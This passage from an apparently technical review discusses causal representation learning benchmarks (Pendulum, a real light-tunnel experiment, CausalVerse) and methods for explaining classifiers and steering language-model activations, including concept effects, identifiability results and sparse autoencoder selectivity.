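The following comparison is an inference from these equations, not a published experiment. One encoder could measure the shadow's length from the dark pixels on the ground, while another could calculate it from the pendulum and the light without using the shadow. Both would return the same number for every Pendulum picture, so they would get the same DCI, MCC, R-squared and any other score that depends only on factors and latents. They would differ only on pictures whose shadow doesn't match the pendulum and light. The data set contains no such pictures, but intervening on the shadow produces them.

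ICM-VAE's score of 0.997 on Pendulum therefore shows that a predictor could infer each label mostly from that label's own latents. It doesn't show that the model had learned to recognize the shadow as a separate object. The edited pictures are better evidence, since changing the shadow didn't change the pendulum or the light. DEAR's version of the data, which has random shadows in a fifth of the pictures, would reveal whether the encoder only calculates the shadow from the pendulum and the light.

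The scores could also be too low. A model with just two latents, the angle and the light, would lose no information, because they determine the shadow. Suppose DCI's predictor learned the shadow formulas and gave the two causes equal importance for each shadow variable. Each latent would then have half its importance for its own factor and a quarter for each shadow variable, for a disentanglement score of 0.25. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, no score accounted for the fact that a model can safely omit a factor that depends on several others.

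The theorem behind ICM-VAE doesn't apply to these pictures either, even apart from the gaps in its proof. It compares models in which every latent has a probability density given its causes and its label, and Pendulum's shadow variables have no such density. The possible combinations of factors form a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, so the pictures can't be used to learn how the decoder should behave away from that surface. A traversal that moves the pendulum without its shadow usually leaves that surface.

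ICM-VAE's other two data sets are less vulnerable because their effects don't follow exactly from the labelled causes. ICM-VAE scored above 0.98 on both, so its results don't depend on Pendulum alone, although its encoder also received the labels.

*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* adds Gaussian noise to both shadow variables, with a standard deviation one tenth of each variable's own. This formally gives the factors four degrees of freedom, but the pendulum and the light still account for about 99 percent of the variance in the shadow, so an encoder that calculated the shadow from those two would still score almost perfectly.

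### Testing each latent for unwanted factors

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose a score that takes correlation between factors into account. They treat latents as measuring instruments and ask whether each one measures only the factors it should. Their test-based measurement exclusivity score, or T-MEX, works as follows:

1. Write down which latents should depend on which factors. For disentangled latents, this is one factor each.
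2. For every latent and factor, run a statistical test of whether the latent still depends on that factor once all the other factors are known.
3. Count the pairs for which the test disagrees with the expected pattern.

Zero is the best result. With factors correlated at 0.8, a latent equal to $\xi_1$ is also correlated with $\xi_2$, but it passes because it doesn't vary among examples with the same $\xi_1$. The latent $\xi_1+0.5\,\xi_2$ fails because it still varies with $\xi_2$ among those examples. The mixture in the worked example would therefore score 2 out of a possible 4, however strongly the factors were correlated.

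Even perfect latents won't always score zero, because statistical tests give false alarms. With four factors, four latents and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 12 pairs should show no dependence, so the tests would produce up to 0.6 errors on average even if they never missed a real dependence. The score also doesn't measure how serious the mixing is, because with enough data the tests detect a trace of another factor as reliably as an equal mixture.

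Joshi and colleagues included T-MEX in their tests, rescaling it so that 1 was the best score. For disentangled latents with five or more factors, it stayed near 1 at every correlation tested. But it gave no result for very small samples, and it still performed poorly when factors were lost or there were surplus latents.

T-MEX would not solve the problem with Pendulum. The light and both shadow variables almost determine the pendulum's angle, and the same is true of each other factor given the rest. With so little variation left to test, even a correct latent could appear not to depend on its own factor. Yao and colleagues' tests assume that the variables have a density, which rules out such exact relationships.

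They also argue that the kind of recovery a user needs depends on the question. An invertible function of a common cause is enough to adjust for it, and several common causes can even stay mixed together. Estimating a treatment's average effect on a latent outcome is more demanding because the scale must also be right. For example, a latent equal to the outcome's cube is perfectly disentangled, but if the treatment raises everyone's outcome from 1 to 2, the latent gives an effect of 7 instead of 1.

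### A real optical experiment

All the results so far come from simulations or constructed latents. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests three methods on a physical device with known inputs. The device, a light tunnel, is a closed chamber with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

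The physics is simple. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the brightness of the lights, except where the camera overexposes. The filters dim the image by an amount that depends on the angle between them, and reflections from their frames reveal each filter's position. But the light source flickers, the sensors add noise, and the filters change how strong this noise is at the camera. To find out how much these details matter, Gamella and colleagues also used a small neural network to generate noiseless images from the same inputs.

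Each method represents a different family:

- **Contrastive.** Buchholz and colleagues' method learns from interventions on one factor at a time. It received 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions.
- **Multiview.** This method compares different recordings of the same moment and should recover the factors they share. Besides the images, it received readings from sensors that respond only to the lights, and readings from a separate sensor for each filter.
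- **Temporal.** A method called CITRIS trained on a sequence of 80,000 time steps, with a record of which factor an intervention had changed at each step.

| Method | Measure | Best value | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | Errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Temporal | R-squared from a factor's own latents | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
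| Temporal | Highest R-squared from the wrong latents | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones, where different random starts also produced very different graphs. The simulated and real images differ mainly in their noise, so Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. Even the score of 0.891 calls for some caution, because the mixed latents in the worked example scored 0.894 with independent factors, and the tunnel's factors were correlated.

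The multiview method recovered the three colours by comparing the images with the light sensors. This was its only success, and the case broke one of its assumptions, because different colour settings can produce similar sensor readings. It didn't recover the filter angles from the images, although the matching sensors measure those angles almost directly. CITRIS failed throughout. Both methods did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones, so noise can't be the main reason for the failures. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of unmet assumptions and training problems, but could not separate the two.

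The images contain the information needed to predict the factors. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted all five factors on new images, with an R-squared of 0.976 on the data for the contrastive and multiview methods and 0.914 on the data for CITRIS. When the researchers trained the multiview method's image encoder with labels, it predicted the filter angles with an R-squared of 0.993. They say these figures are not comparable with the three methods' scores, because those methods had no labels. The check shows only that the task is possible and that the encoder was capable of it.

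Gamella and colleagues tried to test the methods fairly. They used the original code where possible, consulted the developers of two of the methods, reproduced earlier synthetic experiments and searched over training settings. Small choices still affected the results, and the contrastive method failed if the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean. After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, they corrected their paper, mainly to clarify that different inputs to the tunnel give different images and to fix a statement about the multiview method's score.

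The experiment provides less evidence about DEAR, CausalVAE and ICM-VAE, because it didn't include any causal generative model trained with factor labels. The success of the small supervised network suggests that DEAR's encoder, which learns from labels and takes only the picture as input, could probably recover the five inputs. But that recovery wouldn't show that the causal prior helps, because an ordinary network can do it too.

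The tunnel also can't be used to test whether a model has learned real causal relationships between the factors. A computer program set the lights and filters according to a graph the researchers made up, and nothing in the tunnel makes the red light affect the green one, so only the step from factors to images was real. The researchers add that a model's failure on such a simple system is informative, but success wouldn't guarantee that it works elsewhere.

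### Larger simulated benchmarks

Other groups have tried to make the simulations harder. *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proposes successors to Pendulum, including a set of 41,160 pictures with eight factors instead of four. CANDLE places rendered objects in photorealistic scenes with six factors, including lighting, object type and size. The 2025 paper on noisy Pendulum data also uses CANDLE.

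*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes of people in rooms, physics experiments, robots and traffic. The scenes have from three to more than 100 causal variables, with known values and a known graph. Users can choose which extra information a method receives, such as a record of interventions, to match its assumptions or break them. Chen and colleagues found that existing methods still struggle, particularly with complex images. Of the ten earlier benchmarks they list, only the light tunnel combines real recordings with known factors.

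A dataset can have many variables but few degrees of freedom. For the physics and robot scenes, the CausalVerse simulator draws some variables at random and calculates the rest from physical laws. This is realistic, but Pendulum computes its shadow the same way, so a high score on those scenes could be ambiguous in the same way unless the evaluation includes pictures that break the usual relationships.

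## Using disentangled latents to explain a model's behaviour

An engineer can use latents to explain a classifier in two ways. One is to train a separate generative model, change one of its latents, decode the result and see whether the classifier's output changes. This shows which features of a picture matter to the classifier. The other is to look for interpretable variables in the classifier's activations, the numbers it computes. Work on image classifiers often uses a separate generative model, while recent work on language models mostly examines activations.

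### The causal effect of a concept

Correlations can make a classifier seem to use something it ignores. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the example of street scenes in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A bicycle classifier will on average give higher scores to pictures with cars, because those pictures are more likely to contain a bicycle. But if its scores stay the same when someone edits the cars out, it isn't using them. Goyal and colleagues therefore define the effect of a yes-or-no concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

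$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid \mathrm{do}(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid \mathrm{do}(C=0)].$$

The hard part is making the new pictures, since anyone with the classifier can run it on them. Goyal and colleagues train a VAE that also receives the concept label and the class label. They then decode the same latents twice, with the concept on and off, and average the difference in the classifier's scores. A variant encodes a real picture, flips the concept label, decodes, and compares the new score with the original one.

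They tested this on two data sets where they could make the edits themselves and so knew the true effect. In one, each picture shows a red or green bar, and the classifier must classify the bar as horizontal or vertical. In the other, the classifier must distinguish bathrooms from showers, and some pictures have an unrelated object pasted in.

| Concept | How common it is in the two classes | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Plain difference in scores |
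|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The decoder-only estimates are close to the truth, while the plain difference in scores overstates every effect. The version that starts from real pictures recovers only about half of the larger effects, perhaps because the encoded latents still contain some of the concept, so flipping the label only partly changes the picture.

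Goyal and colleagues also measured the effect of blonde hair on a gender classifier for CelebA faces. The true effect is unknown, so they compared their estimates with one obtained using StarGAN, an image-editing network. The estimate from the version of their method that starts from real pictures was within about 0.01 of the StarGAN estimate. But the StarGAN estimate also comes from editing real pictures and comparing scores, so both could be too low for the same reason.

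### Direct and total effects

Goyal and colleagues' intervention changes one concept and keeps all the others fixed. This is enough for cars and bicycles, because neither causes the other. When one concept causes another, there are two effects to measure, and they can be very different.

Suppose smiling raises the chance of an open mouth from 0.2 to 0.7. A classifier scores a face based only on the mouth, giving 0.9 if it is open and 0.1 if it is closed. What effect does smiling have on the score?

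- A traversal changes the smile and holds the mouth fixed. The score doesn't move, so the effect is 0.
- An intervention changes the smile and lets the mouth respond. The average score is $0.2(0.9)+0.8(0.1)=0.26$ without a smile and $0.7(0.9)+0.3(0.1)=0.66$ with one, so the effect is 0.40.

Both answers are right, because zero is the direct effect of smiling and 0.40 is its total effect, all of which goes through the mouth. An engineer checking whether the classifier uses smiling itself needs the direct effect, while someone in a photograph who wants to know whether smiling would raise their score needs the total effect. Goyal and colleagues' definition gives the direct effect, but a model such as DEAR can give either, depending on whether the user updates the downstream latents.

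Now suppose the smile latent is entangled, so that turning it up adds a smile and always opens the mouth. The traversal then raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, an apparent effect of 0.8, which is neither the direct effect nor the total effect. If the latent closed the mouth instead, smiling would appear to lower the same classifier's score by 0.8. The apparent effect depends on how the latent mixes the two factors, which can't be determined from the scores.

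Disentangled latents keep the estimate of the direct effect correct, but estimating the total effect also requires the right graph. If the arrow between the smile and the mouth were reversed, the total effect would be estimated as 0. Similarly, DEAR's false arrow from "young" to "gender" in CelebA would make age seem to influence a classifier that uses only gender.

Some classifiers have effects that can't be divided between concepts. Suppose the score is 0.9 for a smile with an open mouth and 0.1 for any other face. Smiling then has a total effect of 0.56. Adding smiles while leaving mouths as they were raises the average score by 0.16, and opening more mouths without adding smiles doesn't change it. The remaining 0.40 comes from making both changes together.

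### Finding influential latents without labels

Goyal and colleagues need someone to choose and label the concepts. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, let the classifier pick them out. Their method needs no labelled concepts and no causal graph, only the classifier's probabilities and gradients. It divides the latents into a group $\alpha$ that should influence the classifier's output $Y$ and a group $\beta$ that accounts for everything else in the picture. Training chooses the decoder $g$ that maximises

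$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(x)\big).$$

$\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated pictures match the data, and in the image experiments it is the usual VAE bound. Without it, the method could find latents that change the classifier's output only by producing pictures unlike any real ones. $I(\alpha;Y)$ is the mutual information between the influential latents and the classifier's output.

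Mutual information normally measures correlation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues started from information flow, a causal version of it that uses the probabilities that result from intervening on the latents. They prove that information flow equals mutual information in their model because its latents are independent. This is one reason they assume independence. They also argue that independent latents give simpler explanations.

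The smile example shows why the proof needs this assumption. Suppose half the faces are smiling and a classifier detects smiles perfectly. Its output then shares 0.19 bits of information with whether the mouth is open, even though opening or closing the mouth doesn't change the output. With dependent latents, the objective would count this shared information as influence.

But independent latents can't match both the smile and the mouth. As in the earlier Gaussian example, they could match the smile and the mouth's noise term, leaving the decoder to compute the mouth. A traversal of the smile latent would then give the total effect, 0.40, instead of the direct effect. A different mixture would give a different number. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues leave causally related latents to future work. They expect learning such latents to be harder than computing their influence.

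The objective also treats the influential latents as a group. If there are two, rotating them into each other changes neither the distribution of pictures nor the mutual information. The method can therefore separate latents that influence the classifier's output from those that don't, but it doesn't guarantee that each influential latent has a distinct meaning.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used one influential latent and seven others to explain a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s. Changing the influential latent turned one digit into the other, while changing the rest altered features such as slant and thickness. Heat maps, which highlight important pixels, can't make this distinction, because the strokes that close the loops of an 8 also show how thick the writing is. They also tested a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats by replacing one latent at a time with a random value. Accuracy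 fell sharply when they replaced an influential latent and hardly at all when they replaced any other. The fall is reassuring but expected, since training had selected these latents for their influence.

### When the explanation is unique

If two sets of concepts fit equally well, an engineer has no reason to prefer one set's explanation over the other's. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues study this problem in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), for concepts in a trained network's embedding, the list of numbers it computes for each picture. In their opening example, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training pictures have dark backgrounds. An explanation that isolates darkness reveals the cause of the mistake, which can stay hidden if darkness is mixed with other concepts.

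They assume that the embedding is an invertible linear mixture of the true factors, and ask when a method can recover those factors without labels, up to their order and scale.

| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on how they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions in the embedding |
| Independent component analysis | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Any invertible linear mixture |
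| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Each factor affects separate pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | None | Perpendicular effects on the pixels, with relative strengths that vary between pictures |

The last two methods suit causally related factors because they allow any dependence between the factors. They also require the network to ignore changes to a picture that no factor could produce. Requiring perpendicular effects is close to the orthogonality that Simon and colleagues require of a decoder. The strengths of the effects have to vary because some divisions are otherwise arbitrary. For example, Leemann and colleagues point out that one could split a sky into left and right halves or upper and lower halves.

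The shadow in Pendulum has the same problem. Its labelled factors, length and centre position, change the same pixels. But one could also describe the shadow by its left and right ends, which change separate pixels. A method that selects for disjoint effects would therefore favour the two ends, each of which is a mixture of the labelled factors.

In tests on Shapes3D with correlated floor and background colours, the disjoint method raised the DCI score of a β-VAE's embedding from 0.50 to 0.64, while principal component analysis lowered it to 0.26. The disjoint method did less well on a classifier's embedding, scoring 0.37 with uncorrelated factors, against 0.65 for independent component analysis. Under a strong correlation it scored higher than independent component analysis, but only by 0.41 to 0.31. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures rarely meet their conditions exactly.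 They also applied the disjoint method to a bird classifier and found a direction that ran from black birds to white ones, but they had no true factors to score it against.

### Matching latents to human concepts

A shadow can be described by its length and position or by its two ends, and the pictures don't determine which description is right. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that the answer depends on who receives the explanation. A doctor and a patient use different concepts, and neither set has to match the factors that generated the data.

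Marconato and colleagues imagine a person turning a knob for each concept while watching the model's latents. The person can name a latent after a concept if it responds only to that concept's knob, and in a simple way, such as always rising or always falling. The researchers call this alignment, and it is stricter than disentanglement. A latent that follows the pendulum's angle but swaps the left and right halves of its swing is still a one-to-one function of the angle, yet few people would recognise it as the angle. When one concept causes another, though, turning the knob for the cause should move both latents. For example, heating metal until its colour changes should move the latents for both temperature and colour.

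A latent can also contain information about a concept it isn't supposed to represent, which is known as concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe a model trained with labels for the shape and size of a small figure that is always in the centre of the picture. If the latents for shape and size can later be used to tell whether the figure is near the top right or the bottom left, position has leaked into them. They measure leakage by how well the latents predict something that depends only on the excluded factor (here, position), compared with a guess that ignores the latents. They first set that factor by intervention, so that an ordinary correlation in the data doesn't count as leakage.

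This works for some causal relations but not others. If half the faces are smiling, a perfect smile latent predicts whether the mouth is open with 75 percent accuracy. Opening and closing mouths at random reduces this to 50 percent, which correctly shows no leakage. But if we make people smile at random to test the mouth latent for leakage from the smile, it still predicts smiling with 75 percent accuracy, because smiling still opens mouths. Marconato and colleagues define leakage for factors that don't cause one another. For causally related factors, we would have to set the smile and the mouth independently.

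### Describing the data or the computation

The main objection to explaining a classifier with a separate generative model is that the generator's latents describe the data, not the classifier's computation. Suppose one classifier recognises open mouths by the teeth and another by the shape of the lips. If they give the same scores to every picture the generator can produce, they get the same explanation. And if a classifier relies on a faint texture that the generator can't reproduce, the explanation will leave it out.

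For many purposes, only the outputs matter. Someone who wants to know whether smiling changes a score doesn't need to know how the classifier detects it. The experiment runs the real classifier, but the answer may not hold for pictures unlike those the generator produces. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) offers a different defence, that explanations fitted after training can lead to scientific discoveries if researchers check them against knowledge of the subject. Its main example is research on type 2 diabetes. That is a good reason to use such explanations to study diabetes, but it doesn't show that they describe how the model works.

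A more direct reply is to build the concepts into the model, so that it has to compute its output from them. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) do this for aircraft control, a driving game and bird classification. They keep a trained network's internal layers fixed and add a new output stage, which turns the last layer into one vector per concept and computes the output from those vectors alone. A vector's length shows whether its concept is present, and its direction shows how the concept appears. Training penalises any effect from absent concepts, requires the present ones to reproduce the correct output together, and requires the contributions of all the concepts to add up.

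Rountree and colleagues can therefore measure each concept's effect by changing its vector. They note that these are effects within the new output stage, which differs from the one the original network used. Requiring contributions to add up also discourages classifiers like the one that responds only to a smile with an open mouth. Training doesn't constrain the direction of each vector, so the vector could also encode other concepts.

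*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to text. Just before predicting the next word, the model splits its internal state into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Each part's contribution to the prediction can be calculated exactly. But this explains only the final step, and the earlier layers that determine which concepts are active are as hard to interpret as before.

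### Steering directions from pairs of texts

Most language models have no such built-in concepts, so researchers search their activations for concepts. The simplest tool is a probe that predicts a concept from the activations. But *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can find a concept that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

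A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. Engineers can steer the model by adding a feature to its activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the features are identifiable if they are close enough to perpendicular, but large language models are unlikely to meet this condition. It adds that even a feature with a single clear meaning may play no distinct causal role.

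In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) restore identifiability by using pairs of texts, such as one describing a pretty pink matte frame and another describing an ugly grey metallic frame. The pairs don't need labels for which concepts changed. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the difference between the two texts' activations from as few changes as possible.

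This works because mixing concepts makes the changes less sparse. Suppose some pairs differ only in language and others only in gender. If each latent matches one concept, each pair changes one latent. If the latents are the sum and difference of the two concepts, every pair changes both, so the limit on the number of changes rules them out. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that the method recovers every concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale, if

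- the activations are a linear function of the concepts;
- the varying concepts have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activations have dimensions;
- for every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include, between them, changes to all the others;
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The concepts may be correlated, and all but one can change in every pair. The table gives MCC scores for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

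| Texts | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public sparse autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattery of the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method has a large advantage for correlated concepts, where the theory predicts one. On the more realistic texts, it does only slightly better than the public autoencoder and worse than a probe with labels.

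To test steering, the researchers compared each recovered direction with the actual difference in activations between two texts that differed in one concept. Higher MCC scores, which measure identifiability, generally went with better matches. A direction for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. However, when they gave the autoencoder more latents than there were varying concepts, the matches improved while MCC fell substantially, so good steering evidently doesn't always require a high MCC. In a test on generated text, the method's gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than the public autoencoder's did.

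### Steering one concept without moving the others

A match between activations doesn't show that steering leaves other concepts unchanged. *RAVEL* (2024) had noted that nobody had compared interpretability methods on how well they isolate individual concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this isolation with four concepts at once. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They controlled how strongly some concepts were correlated, then compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

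The features looked good by the usual measures. Most tracked only one concept, so their DCI disentanglement was high, but their completeness was low because each concept was spread over about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each concept and set it to five times its highest normal value. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed. They define selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in the others. The table gives the results for weakly correlated concepts.

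| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, average | Pythia-70M, best feature | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "news", so each averages roughly 40 to 50 percent of the intended effect. The sparse shift autoencoder, the only one of the three with an identifiability guarantee, was less selective on average than the Top-K version.

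The features didn't interfere with one another, however. Steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R-squared of at least 0.98. This can happen even when selectivity is low. Suppose one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and another raises past tense by 2. Steering both raises past tense by 3, which is the sum of their separate effects, even though the first feature changes two concepts.

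Mueller and colleagues interpret the side effects as entanglement, but some could be total effects. A language model may have learned from ordinary text that fantasy stories are usually in the past tense. If its later layers use that association, steering towards fantasy will also shift the tense, even if the feature represents only fantasy. Separating the two explanations would require holding the model's representation of tense fixed while steering, as a traversal holds the mouth fixed. The study is also small, as they acknowledge, with four concepts and artificial sentences.

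Another possible cause is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary probes often pick directions with little causal effect. Restricting the probes to directions that later layers respond to improved median steering performance by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3 percent.

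Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, change the language model itself. If two features of length 1 have an inner product, or overlap, of 0.3, adding 2 units of one also adds 0.6 to the reading of the other. They prove an upper bound on the average error after an intervention, which grows with the squared overlaps between features. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it on mathematics problems.

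The overlaps can't all be zero, because the autoencoder has 65,536 features and the model's activations have only 2,304 dimensions. Even in the best arrangement, the typical overlap is about 0.02. But only 20 features are active at a time, so most overlaps don't matter at any given moment.

The penalty didn't reduce accuracy on a standard set of arithmetic word problems. In one example, the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model rewrote the problem to be about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer, 624. They report that a stronger penalty made interventions more isolated across 3,960 such problems. Names are an easy case, though, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. Mueller and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because features that don't interact can still each affect several concepts. Any explanation found this way applies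 to the fine-tuned model, which may not work the same way as the original.
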